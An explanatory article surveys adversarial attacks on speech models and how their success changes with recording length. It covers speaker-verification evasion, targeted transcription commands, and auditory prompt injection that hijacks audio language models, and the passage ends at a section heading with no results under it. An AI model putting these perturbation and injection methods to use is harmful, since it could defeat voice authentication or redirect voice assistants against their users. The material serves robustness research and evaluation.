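# Testing adversarial attacks on audio of different lengths

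## How speech models handle recordings of different lengths, and what an attack on them is

An adversarial attack on a speech model is a small, deliberate change to a recording that makes the model give a wrong answer. An attack may make a bank's voice check reject a real customer, or make a transcription service write down words that nobody spoke. Researchers usually summarize an attack by its success rate, which is the share of recordings on which it achieves its stated goal. They often measure this rate with a fixed-length test, in which they cut or pad every recording to the same duration. But recordings outside the laboratory range from one-second commands to hour-long meetings, and the success rate changes with duration. A length-agnostic test measures the success rate over a range of durations.

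### Recordings as numbers

A computer stores sound as a waveform, a list of numbers (samples) that track the air pressure at the microphone. Speech models mostly use 16,000 samples a second. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), an early paper on attacking speech recognition, treats a recording as a vector of signed 16-bit integers at that rate, so each sample lies between −32,768 and 32,767. Three seconds of speech is then 48,000 numbers and thirty seconds is 480,000, and an attacker who has the file can change any of them.

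Many networks first slice the waveform into short overlapping frames and measure the energy at different pitches in each. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, uses 25-millisecond frames, starts a new one every 10 milliseconds and represents each with 80 numbers (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). At that spacing, a 3-second recording gives about 300 frames and a 30-second one about 3,000.

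### Recognising a speaker, transcribing speech, detecting synthetic speech

Speaker recognition starts with enrolment: a person supplies one or more recordings, and the network turns them into a speaker embedding, a vector of fixed size that represents the voice. In ECAPA-TDNN, a common speaker model, the vector usually has 192 numbers. When a new recording arrives, the system computes its embedding and compares it with the stored one, often by cosine similarity:

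cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows.

Bai and Zhang (2020), in *Speaker Recognition Based on Deep Learning*, distinguish two uses of this similarity score. Verification checks a claimed identity and accepts it if the score passes a preset threshold. Identification compares the recording with every enrolled speaker and picks the best match. Identification is closed-set if the speaker must be one of those enrolled, and open-set if the speaker might not be. An attacker has to push the score across the threshold to defeat verification, but only has to make another enrolled speaker score slightly higher than the correct one to defeat closed-set identification. The same fall in similarity can therefore defeat one system but not the other.

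Verification systems can accept impostors or reject genuine speakers, and changing the acceptance threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. *DAME* (Jung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without any attack, an ECAPA-TDNN baseline on the VoxCeleb1 benchmark had an EER of 1.08% with full-length recordings and 4.84% with 5 seconds of enrolment speech and 1 second of test speech.

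Speech recognition turns a recording into text. The usual measure of its errors is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "call the bank before noon" and the model outputs "call a bank noon", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the WER is 2/5, or 40%. Because added words count, the rate can exceed 100%. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, raised it to 118% with an attack on open-source recognisers. Harmless differences in formatting also count as errors, so Radford and colleagues standardised the text before scoring Whisper.

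Synthetic-speech detection sorts recordings into human speech and speech that a machine has generated or altered. Detectors commonly output one score per recording, so researchers use the EER here as well, with synthetic speech taking the place of the impostor. Xuan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Fake-Mamba* that their best detector had an EER of 9.75% on recordings under 3 seconds and 2.71% on those over 6 seconds, again with no adversarial attack. The field's main public challenge first included adversarial attacks in its fifth edition, which Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) describe in *ASVspoof 5*.

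### Pooling and fixed windows

A speaker model has to turn 300 frames or 3,000 frames into the same 192 numbers. It does this by pooling, which in its simplest form is an average over time. If the network computes a vector h for each of T frames, the pooled vector is

u = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Suppose each h has only two numbers, and three frames give (2, 0), (4, 1) and (0, 2). Their average is (2, 1), and an hour of speech would also average to two numbers. Statistics pooling adds the standard deviation of each feature, a measure of how much it varied. Attention pooling replaces the plain average with a weighted one, on the reasoning that some frames carry more information about the speaker than others. *Guided Speaker Embedding* (2024) describes how ECAPA-TDNN does this. The encoder produces one vector per frame, a small scoring network assigns the weights, and a softmax makes the weights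 positive and scales them to add up to 1 over the recording. The pooled result then becomes the speaker embedding.

The other solution is a fixed window, where the network accepts only one duration and the engineer cuts or pads each clip to fit. AASIST, a publicly released detector of synthetic speech, works this way. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) used it to check cloned voices and followed the detector's original protocol, truncating each clip or padding it with silence to 64,600 samples, just over 4 seconds. With that preparation, AASIST would not receive about 26 seconds of a 30-second call.

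Some systems combine the two. Yin and Zhao (2026), in *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5*, built a detector that pools over frames, but only inside a window of 64,000 samples (4 seconds). They repeat shorter clips to fill the window. For longer clips, they take five evenly spaced windows and average the outputs. Five windows cover at most 20 seconds, so the detector skips at least 10 seconds of a 30-second recording, in the gaps between windows.

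A fixed input window is a design choice, and some detectors don't have one. *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2025) kept every test file at its original duration. However, a model that accepts any duration may have been trained on only one. Jung and colleagues trained their baseline speaker models on 2-second crops, and Xuan and colleagues trained their detectors on 4.175-second segments, although both use pooling, which lets a model accept other lengths.

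Longer recordings need longer transcripts, so speech recognisers cannot reduce a whole recording to one vector in the same way. DeepSpeech, which Carlini and Wagner attacked, outputs character probabilities for every frame, 50 times a second. Whisper instead transcribes long audio in successive 30-second windows, using the timestamps it predicts to decide where the next window begins. Radford and colleagues warn that a bad transcription in one window can harm the transcription of later windows, which suggests that a disturbance early in a call could cause errors well after the disturbance ends.

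Transcription systems have long normally used windows of about this size, but they no longer need to. Flynn and Ragni (2026), in *Beyond the Utterance*, trained recognisers at ten sequence lengths from 10 seconds to an hour. The system in the *VIBEVOICE-ASR Technical Report* (2026) processes 60 minutes of audio in a single pass by compressing it to 7.5 steps a second, or 27,000 steps in total.

### What an attack changes

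In the standard case, the attacker adds a signal δ, called the perturbation, to a recording x of the same length, so that the model receives x + δ and produces a different output. A limit on the size of δ keeps the change quiet. Other attacks filter the recording, and Liu and colleagues add a short sound before it.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) expresses how strong an added perturbation is, in decibels:

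SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the perturbation)

A higher SNR means a weaker perturbation. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the perturbation, and at 30 dB it has 1,000 times. Carlini and Wagner instead compared the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the speech, which gives a negative decibel figure. Their average of −31 dB is roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. It is not equivalent to an SNR of 31 dB, and converting between the two measures requires the waveforms.

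An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, such as when a voice check fails to recognise Anna, whoever it takes her for. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer, for instance that Anna's recording must pass as Boris's or that a weather report must be transcribed as "open the front door". Targeted attacks are harder because they must produce one particular output. Verification and synthetic-speech detection have only two possible outputs, so the only remaining distinction is which error the attack causes, such as rejecting a genuine speaker or accepting an impostor.

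Counting any wrong transcription as a successful attack is too loose, since one misspelt word would qualify. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) therefore counted a success only when the character edits exceeded half the length of the original transcript. Carlini and Wagner, whose attack was targeted, required an exact match with the chosen phrase. At similar loudness, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues reported 89% success on unseen recordings and Carlini and Wagner reported 100%, but these rates use different definitions of success.

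Attacks also differ in how many recordings one perturbation is meant to work on. A per-recording attack computes a new perturbation for each clip, as when someone doctors a voicemail before sending it. Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour of computing for a single example, or a few minutes each when they ran ten together. *DUAP* (2026) describes this approach as typical of attacks on speaker recognition as well. A universal perturbation is one signal meant to work on many recordings, including ones the attacker has never heard, like a faint buzz that a phone app adds to every call. According to *TransferBreaker* (2026), reusing one signal lets an attack cover many recordings but makes it somewhat less effective on each.

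Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's parameters and gradients, which show which way to nudge each sample. Someone who downloads an open speaker model and tunes a perturbation against it has this access. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) ranks white-box attackers as the most powerful. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs, like a caller who tries recordings on a bank's phone line and notes which ones get through. One black-box method is to build the perturbation on an available model and hope it also works on the hidden one. Neekhara and colleagues tried this with a perturbation tuned on DeepSpeech. At their loudest setting, it succeeded on 88% of recordings with DeepSpeech and 63% with a recogniser of a different design. At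 a quieter setting, the figures were 72% and 27%.

### Three lengths that papers confuse

"Length" can refer to the recording, the perturbation or the text that a targeted attack tries to produce. "Duration" here means the length of the recording in seconds.

The perturbation need not be as long as the recording, and its length alone doesn't determine how much of the recording it changes. Neekhara and colleagues fixed theirs at 150,000 samples, a little over 9 seconds, and cropped it or padded it with silence to fit each recording. A 5-second recording therefore gets roughly the first half of the perturbation, while a 15-second recording ends with 5.6 seconds of clean speech. Karimov, Varlamov and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Loss-Enhanced Universal Adversarial Patches for Sustainable Speaker Privacy*, tiled a 0.2-second perturbation, repeating it end to end to cover the whole recording,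 so a 3-second clip contains 15 copies and a 30-second clip contains 150. The sound that Liu and colleagues put in front of the speech lasts around a second and covers none of the speech. A one-second sound makes up a quarter of what the model receives when it precedes a 3-second command, and about 3% when it precedes a 30-second message.

Text length matters only for targeted attacks on transcription. DeepSpeech outputs at most one character per frame, so a 3-second clip can yield no more than 150 characters. Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character in the target phrase added about 0.1 dB of distortion, while a longer original phrase made the attack easier. They thought the two effects roughly cancelled but could not confirm this statistically. If a tester gives longer recordings longer target phrases, the effect of duration may therefore not show in the results.

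### From a 3-second clip to a 30-second call

Suppose an attack succeeds on 75% of 3-second clips. What does that say about a 30-second call?

If the system uses only the first 3 seconds of the call, the attack may well succeed 75% of the time again. If it cuts the call into ten 3-second pieces, the success rate depends on how it combines them. If the pieces were independent, the chance of fooling the system on all ten would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, and the chance of fooling it on at least one would be almost 100%. These figures are only a guide, because real pieces share a voice, a phone line and perhaps a perturbation, so they are not independent. If the system pools all 30 seconds into one embedding, the success rate can't be calculated from the 3-second result. Measuring it requires running the attack at 30 seconds, as Karimov and colleagues did for speaker identification, where the system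 was easier to fool with 3-second clips.

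## Why attack success changes with the duration of the recording

Karimov and colleagues found a speaker-identification system easier to fool with 3-second clips than with longer ones, but longer recordings are not always harder to attack. They give the speaker model more evidence about the voice, but also give the attacker more signal to alter. Which effect is larger depends mainly on the attacker's goal, the strength of the perturbation and the share of the recording it covers.

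### Longer speech gives a steadier embedding

The vector that a speaker model computes for one frame depends on the voice, but also on the sound being spoken, the background noise and much else. Li and Lee (2026), in *U3-xi*, write the vector for frame t as a sum:

z_t = h + ε_t

Here h represents the speaker and is constant throughout the recording, while ε_t is a random error that changes from frame to frame. Averaging over the frames keeps h, and the errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent and have the same variance, the variance of the average is the variance of a single frame's error divided by the number of frames. A 30-second recording has ten times as many frames as a 3-second one, so the variance of its average is a tenth as large, and the typical error, the square root of the variance, is about a third as large.

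Real frames vary in how informative they are, so Li and Lee's network estimates a precision (the inverse of the variance) for each one. The precision of the whole estimate is the sum of the frame precisions plus a constant for the model's prior assumptions. A clear vowel might add a lot and a breath almost nothing, so the precision depends more on the amount of usable speech than on the length of the recording. A 30-second voicemail full of pauses may give no better an estimate of the voice than 10 seconds of steady talk.

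*Neural i-vectors* (2020) shows the same pattern for i-vectors, an older kind of speaker embedding that includes an estimate of its uncertainty. The paper plots 50 plausible vectors for each of 30 recordings by five men. The vectors are widely scattered for short recordings and close together for long ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula for an i-vector's uncertainty gives a smaller value as the number of frames grows, whether or not the vector has become more accurate.

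Error rates, a more direct check, also show that speaker verification is less accurate on short recordings. The error rate of Jung and colleagues' ECAPA-TDNN baseline was over four times as high with one second of test speech as with full recordings. When a clip is very short, even a fraction of a second can matter. *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* (2026) compares speech chunks of up to about one second with the same chunks cut to 700 milliseconds. The cut worsened verification by about 1.0 point for the speaker model TitaNet-Small and by 2.0 to 2.2 points for another model, CAM++.

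This unsteadiness helps an attacker who wants any wrong answer. The embedding of a 3-second clip may by chance lie part of the way towards another enrolled speaker, so the perturbation only has to move it the rest of the way. A 30-second clip has less chance error to exploit. But a longer recording can also help the attacker. If a perturbation is strong enough on its own to move the average embedding closer to another speaker than to the true one, only chance errors can keep the identification correct, and a longer recording reduces those errors.

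### A perturbation that covers part of the recording is diluted

Averaging over frames weakens the effect of a perturbation that ends before the recording does. Suppose a 3-second perturbation shifts every frame it covers by the same amount. The average over a 3-second clip shifts by that full amount, but the average over a 30-second clip shifts by only a tenth as much, because the other 27 seconds of frames are clean.

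The clearest measurement of dilution comes from speech recognition, even though recognisers don't reduce a recording to a single average. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) added one 4-second universal perturbation to the start of every utterance in two LibriSpeech test sets, which contain 2,620 and 2,939 audiobook clips. The attack succeeded if the recogniser returned an empty transcript. It succeeded on 14.7% of one set and 19.0% of the other against RNN-T, a design that processes audio in order and emits text as it goes. Success dropped sharply for utterances longer than 4 seconds, because the clean speech after the perturbation still produced words.

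Loudness did not make up for the missing coverage. Lu and colleagues did not try to hide this perturbation, and its peak was 6 to 7 dB above the speech's.

The same test also shows that the share of the recording that the perturbation covers does not always determine success, because clean speech protects a recogniser only if the recogniser gives it some weight. Against LAS, a recogniser that uses attention to select the relevant part of the audio for each piece of text, a 4-second perturbation succeeded on more than 99% of both sets. The attention weights concentrated on the perturbed opening, and the model then ended its transcript without using the rest of the audio.

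Lu and colleagues also tried playing the 4-second sound before the speech instead of over it. RNN-T returned an empty transcript for 41.2% and 47.4% of the two sets, and the success rate was nearly the same for short and long utterances. They suspect that the sound leaves the decoder in a bad internal state before any speech arrives, so the length of the speech makes little difference. Comparing the added and prepended attacks only on clips of up to 4 seconds would therefore miss the main difference between them.

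### A simple model of steadiness and dilution

A small calculation illustrates how the two effects combine in a speaker-identification system that averages over time. Its values are arbitrary and do not describe any real system.

Let g be the gap to the nearest rival, meaning how far the embedding must move before another enrolled speaker scores higher than the correct one. The attack pushes each second that it covers by b towards that rival. If it covers a share c of the clip, the average moves by b·c. The average also carries a random error, with a standard deviation of σ for one second of speech and σ/√T for T seconds. The attack succeeds when the push and the error together exceed g, which happens with probability

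success = Φ((b·c − g) · √T / σ)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value.

If g = 1 and σ = 2, and a weak attack with b = 0.8 covers the whole clip, the expression in the brackets at 3 seconds is (0.8 − 1) × 1.73 / 2, or about −0.17. The success rate is then Φ(−0.17), or about 43%. At 30 seconds the expression is about −0.55, and the success rate is 29%. The table also includes a stronger attack, both attacks with a single 3-second perturbation that is never repeated, and a system under no attack.

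| Attack | 3 s | 10 s | 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (b = 0.8), whole clip covered | 43% | 38% | 29% |
| Strong (b = 1.2), whole clip covered | 57% | 62% | 71% |
| Weak, one 3-second perturbation | 43% | 11% | 0.6% |
| Strong, one 3-second perturbation | 57% | 16% | 0.8% |
| None (b = 0) | 19% | 6% | 0.3% |

With full coverage, whether success rises or falls with duration depends on whether b is larger than g. The weak attack, with b below g, falls short of the rival on average and succeeds only when the random error helps, so it succeeds less often on long clips. The strong attack, with b above g, overshoots on average and succeeds more often as clips get longer. If b equals g, success is 50% at every duration.

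Longer recordings can make an attack less successful if the perturbation covers only part of the clip, because the unperturbed audio dilutes its effect. As the recording gets longer, the strong attack's success rate rises from 57% to 71% if the perturbation covers the whole clip, but falls to 0.8% if it stops after 3 seconds. In a 30-second recording, a single 3-second perturbation moves the average by only 0.12, against a gap of 1. A test that used only 3-second clips would give both versions of the attack the same score.

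The last row shows that even with no attack, the model picks the wrong speaker in 19% of 3-second clips, so part of the 43% comes from errors it would have made anyway.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that each second of audio adds independent information. In practice, the microphone, the room and perhaps a speaker's sore throat affect the whole recording, so the errors they cause do not average out. If we add an error that does not shrink with duration, with a standard deviation of 0.5, to the one that does, the weak attack's success rate falls only from 44% to 37% between 3 and 30 seconds, and the strong attack's rises only from 56% to 63%. Real success rates may therefore change less with duration than the √T term implies, especially for long recordings.

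The formula also uses the same gap for every speaker. Suppose instead that half the speakers have a gap of 0.8 and the other half have a gap of 1.2, with b = 1. Between 3 and 30 seconds, success rises from 57% to 71% for the first group and falls from 43% to 29% for the second. The average is 50% at both durations, so a flat curve over a whole test set can hide opposite trends among its speakers.

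The formula includes only one rival speaker, but a real system may have thousands enrolled. With more speakers, a random error is more likely to land near one of them, which probably makes short clips even easier to misidentify. An attack aimed at one particular speaker faces a larger g than an attack that succeeds with any misidentification. Since a larger g makes it more likely that b falls short, duration could have opposite effects on the success of the two kinds of attack, even on the same recordings. For verification, g is the distance to the acceptance threshold.

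Treating the push b as constant is a more serious simplification. An attacker who tunes a new perturbation for each recording has ten times as many samples to adjust at 30 seconds as at 3, perhaps with the same amount of computation. A universal perturbation may work best at the duration the attacker trained it on. In either case, b would change with the duration T, and the formula does not show by how much.

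Finally, real networks don't simply average the frames. Attention pooling, for instance, can give the perturbed frames more or less weight than their share of the clip. Training also affects how well a model handles short clips. When Jung and colleagues trained ECAPA-TDNN on 1-second as well as 2-second crops, the error rate with one second of test speech fell from 4.84% to 3.97%. The σ in the formula therefore depends partly on the model, not only on human speech.

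### Context can repair a transcript or spread the damage

A speech recogniser can use context to help identify a word hidden by noise. In "the train leaves from platform ___ at noon", for example, the rest of the sentence narrows down what the missing word could be. Longer utterances tend to offer more context, so they might be harder to disrupt.

In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on live speech. The attack always covers 3 seconds, at an SNR of 20 dB. Their main target was the recogniser wav2vec 2.0, which had a WER of about 2% on clean LibriSpeech recordings. They counted the attack as successful when it raised an utterance's WER by at least 10 percentage points. It succeeded less often on long transcripts than on medium ones, which they attribute to recovery from context.

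Attacks could also succeed less often on longer recordings because WER divides the number of errors by the number of words, even if the recogniser repairs none of the errors. If an attack adds three word errors, WER rises by 25 points for a 12-word utterance, which counts as a success, but by only 7.5 points for a 40-word utterance, which does not.

Counting errors only inside the 3 perturbed seconds removes this effect. Xie and colleagues did so when they played perturbations built on wav2vec 2.0 to a related recogniser, HuBERT. Their results give mixed support to the idea that a longer clean opening provides context that helps the recogniser recover. For attacks with no processing delay, the median WER inside the window fell from 55.6% when the perturbation began one second into the utterance to 14.3% when it began four seconds in, which fits this idea. But over the same range it rose from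 20.0% to 33.3% with a half-second delay, and from 33.3% to 50.0% with a one-second delay. Later starting points also need longer utterances, so each figure comes from a somewhat different set of clips.

The same kind of attack had almost no effect on Whisper. Xie and colleagues tried four attacks, all built on other recognisers, at 12 timings each against the small version of Whisper. The median WER inside the perturbed window was 0% in all 48 cases, and the overall WER stayed within about 1.5 points of its clean level of 4%. They point out that Whisper's decoder can override a damaged stretch of sound and that its 30-second window includes clean audio on both sides of the damage. Context is one plausible reason for the result. Others are that Whisper computes different input features and that none of the attacks was tuned on it. An attacker with access to Whisper's gradients might do much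 better.

Context can also carry errors forward, as it can between Whisper's successive windows. The sound that Lu and colleagues placed before the speech disrupted RNN-T on long utterances about as often as on short ones. A long recording gives a recogniser more context for correcting a local error, but that error can also affect more of the transcript. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the decoder returns to a normal state after the perturbation ends.

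### A chosen transcript needs room

An attacker who wants a particular sentence needs a recording long enough to hold the words. DeepSpeech can output at most one character per frame, but an attack gets harder as more text is fitted into the same length of audio, well before it reaches that limit.

*DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) measures crowding by the target phone rate, the number of speech sounds (phones) in the target text per second of audio. The paper's standard attack hid the phrase "send secret financial report" in clips of about 5 seconds at a rate of about 4.8 phones per second, so the phrase has roughly 24 phones. The same phrase would need a rate of 12 phones per second in a 2-second clip and 0.8 in a 30-second one.

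Eisenhofer and colleagues ran 400 attacks on a recogniser built with the Kaldi toolkit, 20 at each rate from 1 to 20 phones per second. They measured the perturbation with a segmental SNR, which averages the signal-to-noise ratios, in decibels, of successive 16-millisecond segments. The segmental SNR fell as the rate rose, meaning the perturbations became stronger relative to the speech, then levelled off beyond about 12 phones per second. Their attacker could make the perturbation as loud as necessary, so higher phone rates led to more noise. Under a fixed limit on strength, higher rates would probably cause more attacks to fail.

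The room for a target phrase may depend on the length of the perturbation instead of the recording. Lu and colleagues placed a 4-second sound before the speech and tried to make LAS output various phrases whatever the speaker said. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time for "thank you", 67% and 72% on the two test sets for "to be or not to be", and about 2% for a ten-word version of the same line. It never succeeded for a 26-word sentence. Word choice also mattered, since "carpe diem" did slightly worse than "thank you", which has the same number of words.

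*Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) includes an early measurement of how the success rate of targeted attacks changes with duration. The researchers were building a detector that spots attackers by their long runs of similar queries, and they took the measurement to choose the length of the music clips in their dataset. The attack produced the intended command every time on clips longer than 3.19 seconds, but below that length its success rate fell as the clips got shorter. Because the computing time for each example grew linearly with duration, they chose clips of 3 or 4 seconds as the best compromise.

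By contrast, the weak attack in the simple model succeeds most easily on short clips. But 3.19 seconds should not be read as a general threshold, because Guo and colleagues give no sample size for the curve and elsewhere recommend at least 4 seconds for CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in songs. If the real limit is on phones per second, a command with twice as many phones would need about twice as much audio. Datasets can end up with a fixed clip length because of choices like the one Guo and colleagues made. They selected clips of 3 to 4 seconds because attacks work at that length at low cost, so success rates on those clips are weak evidence of how attacks perform on shorter recordings.

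### Audio language models

More recent attacks target audio language models, which take sound together with spoken or written instructions and generate an answer. The attacker still wants a particular output, but the model can use the audio in many more ways.

*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) trained three universal perturbations, one for each target phrase, and tested them on Qwen2-Audio. One test set, Speech Commands, consists of one-second keywords. The others contain longer speech. MInDS-14 has telephone-style recordings, and LibriSpeech has audiobooks. Each success rate is the share of 1,000 recordings where the output matched the target phrase, with some alternative spellings allowed for "Hey Qwen".

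| Target phrase | One-second commands | MInDS-14 | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey Qwen" | 61.0% | 78.1% | 79.4% |
| "Unlock the door" | 85.5% | 97.7% | 94.5% |
| "I will delete your data" | 93.6% | 92.0% | 89.0% |

Two of the phrases worked less often on the one-second clips, as expected if targeted attacks need enough audio to modify, but the third worked slightly more often. With 1,000 recordings each, the gap between 93.6% and 92.0% could be chance, but the gap between 93.6% and 89.0% is too large to be.

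The exception is the longest phrase, which does not fit well with the idea of a phone-rate limit. "I will delete your data" has about 16 phones and "Hey Qwen" about six, yet the short phrase lost the most on one-second clips. An audio language model generates its answer from an internal representation of the sound, and may not need a separate stretch of audio for each word. Ziv and colleagues suggest that the wake phrase does worse because of both the short duration and the particular speech sounds in Speech Commands. Their comparison cannot separate these two effects, because the datasets differ in accent, recording quality and content as well as duration. Cutting the same recordings to several durations would isolate the effect of duration.

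Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied duration more directly in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. In their scenario, an attacker alters a recording that someone else later gives to a voice assistant, which then pursues the attacker's aim instead of the user's. They report two success rates, one for output that contains the exact target response and one for behaviour that matches the attacker's intention. In their standard set-up, they test each altered recording with 100 user instructions that were not used to build the attack.

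Chen and colleagues first altered the whole recording and varied its length, using the model Voxtral-Mini. With 7.5 seconds of speech, the exact-response rate was at least 71% across the types of misbehaviour they tried, and the behaviour rate was at least 63%. With 10 seconds, these minimums rose to 87% and 75%. They attribute the rise to having more audio to perturb. The result agrees with the 2023 finding that targeted attacks fail on short clips, although here success was still rising at durations well above 3.19 seconds.

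A second experiment used much longer recordings, of 1 to 10 minutes, with only 15 seconds of each altered. It tested a different model, Gemma-3n, and a single goal: making the model act as if it could not perceive the audio. Because of these differences, the results of the two experiments can't be read as a single trend across durations.

| Duration of recording | Share altered | Exact response | Intended behaviour |
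|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 25% | 100% | 97% |
| 3 min | 8.3% | 100% | 85% |
| 5 min | 5% | 95% | 76% |
| 7 min | 3.6% | 82% | 73% |
| 9 min | 2.8% | 78% | 63% |
| 10 min | 2.5% | 66% | 58% |

Success falls as the altered share shrinks, but much more slowly than in the averaging model, where altering 10% of the clip left almost no chance of success. Here, altering 2.5% of the recording still produced the intended behaviour more than half the time. Attention probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues designed the perturbation to draw more of the model's attention to the altered audio, and found that successful attacks did this. They also optimised the 15 seconds inside each long recording, so the perturbation could be tailored to the clean audio around it, unlike a universal perturbation.

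Altering 30 seconds of the 10-minute recording instead of 15 brought the behaviour rate back up from 58% to 89%. The rate for a 5-minute recording with 15 altered seconds was only 76%, even though 5% of the recording was altered in both cases. If each figure comes from about 100 trials, this 13-point difference is probably more than chance. But the trials vary the user's instruction, not the recording, so the difference could still reflect the particular clips. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that the number of altered seconds matters as well as their share.

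## What the 2025 length-agnostic test of speaker recognition did and found

Karimov and colleagues studied how people can protect their privacy by adding a perturbation to their own recordings before sending or publishing them, so that software cannot recognise the voice. Because the perturbation has to work on a brief voice message as well as a long interview, they proposed both a new universal perturbation and a length-agnostic way to test one in May 2025.

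### The charge of overfitting to one duration

Karimov and colleagues argue that earlier researchers trained and tested universal perturbations on clips of a single duration. They believe such perturbations overfit, working well at that duration but worse at others, and so are not really universal.

Karimov and colleagues' main example is the Anonymous Speakers attack from *Universal Adversarial Attack Against Speaker Recognition Models*. Hanina, Zolfi and colleagues (2024) designed it to hide any speaker, including people whose voices were not used to train it. They tested it on several speaker models and reported that it greatly reduced the similarity between a speaker's perturbed and original embeddings while keeping the signal-to-noise ratio high. According to Karimov and colleagues, the perturbation is as long as the clips used to train it, so it does not repeat over a longer recording.

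Karimov and colleagues also criticise two attacks that repeat a short perturbation, from *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) and *Transferable universal adversarial perturbations against speaker recognition systems* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2024). They say both were still trained and tested at one fixed duration. This is only partly right for Li and colleagues, who trained on random 0.2-second slices of speech but tested on recordings of varying length, repeating the perturbation to cover each one. Li and colleagues report one success rate per dataset and setting, so a reader can't tell whether short or long recordings were easier to attack.

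### Training on 20-second clips

During training, Karimov and colleagues repeated their 0.2-second perturbation (3,200 samples) 100 times to cover each 20-second clip. Each sample value therefore affected the clip at 100 different moments, so the values had to work across all of them, whatever sound the speaker was making.

The clips came from VoxCeleb2, a large public collection of celebrity speech. Karimov and colleagues used about 61,000 clips for training, 5,000 for validation, and another 10,000, from speakers absent from the training set, for testing. They padded training clips shorter than 20 seconds by repeating them. They avoided zero padding because training might have produced a perturbation that attacked the added silence instead of the speech. Repeating a clip adds no new information about the speaker, but it keeps speech under every copy of the perturbation.

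They also equalised the loudness of the clips, since a fixed perturbation is relatively stronger on a quiet recording than on a loud one. To show that loudness varied, they plotted each clip's ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared samples. This is a poor measure of loudness for clips of different durations, because it grows with the number of samples. A 30-second clip has ten times as many samples as a 3-second clip, so at equal loudness its norm is about 3.2 times as large. Unless they computed the norms after padding, some of the spread in their plot reflects duration. The correction does not have this problem, because they used a software library that measures loudness directly.

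The victim was ECAPA-TDNN, and the attack was white-box. Training minimised the sum of two terms:

L = cos(f(x), f(x + δ)) + 30 · L_TV

Here f(x) is the embedding of the original clip and δ is the tiled perturbation. The cosine term pushes the perturbed embedding away from the original one. L_TV, which Karimov and colleagues call the exponential total variation loss, is meant to make the perturbation less noticeable. It compares each sample of the perturbation with the next:

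- If the next sample is larger in absolute value, the penalty is exp(increase) − 1.
- If it is not larger but has the opposite sign, the penalty is exp(its absolute value) − 1.
- Otherwise there is no penalty.

A step from 0.002 to 0.005 therefore adds about 0.003 to the loss, while a step from 0.005 back to 0.002 adds nothing. The exponential makes little difference because Karimov and colleagues clipped the perturbation to between −0.01 and 0.01 after every update, and exp(0.01) − 1 is 0.01005, only half a percent more than 0.01. In practice, the loss is close to the sum of the increases and sign changes.

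### Results on clips of natural length

For their main comparison, Karimov and colleagues limited the test clips to 20 seconds but did not pad the shorter ones. They report the fooling rate, the signal-to-noise ratio, Whisper's word error rate on the perturbed speech, and PESQ, a measure of speech quality.

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) is a standard measure from telephony. It aligns the original and altered recordings in time, estimates how much worse the altered one would sound to a listener, and gives a score from −0.5 to 4.5, where higher is better. Li and colleagues describe the noise as noticeable but not intrusive at a score of 3.00, and as a little intrusive at 2.33.

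| Perturbation | Fooling rate | SNR | PESQ | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimov and colleagues, new loss | 75.70% | 19.18 dB | 2.68 | 52.6% |
| Karimov and colleagues, ℓ2 loss | 74.80% | 17.54 dB | 2.48 | 94.1% |
| Hanina and colleagues | 67.94% | 19.37 dB | 2.74 | 73.2% |

The middle row shows a version trained with a conventional penalty on the perturbation's ℓ2 norm. Its perturbations had about 46% more power than those of the version trained with the new loss, yet they fooled the model on slightly fewer clips, so the new loss seems to give a better trade-off. The largest improvement is in WER.

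The new perturbation fooled the model on 7.8 percentage points more of the clips than the attack by Hanina and colleagues did. Its SNR was 0.19 dB lower, which means it had about 4% more power, probably too little to explain the gap. Karimov and colleagues conclude that their method also has better perceptual quality than existing approaches, but in their own table the older attack has both a better PESQ score (2.74 against 2.68) and a better SNR.

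A WER of 52.6%, or about one error for every two words, is high for a privacy tool that is supposed to leave the words intact. It is unclear how much of this error the perturbation caused, because Karimov and colleagues give no WER for the unperturbed clips and do not say where the correct transcripts came from.

The 75.7% is an average over whatever durations the test clips had. If the attack works more often on short clips, a test set with more of them would give a higher figure for the same perturbation.

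### Results at eight durations

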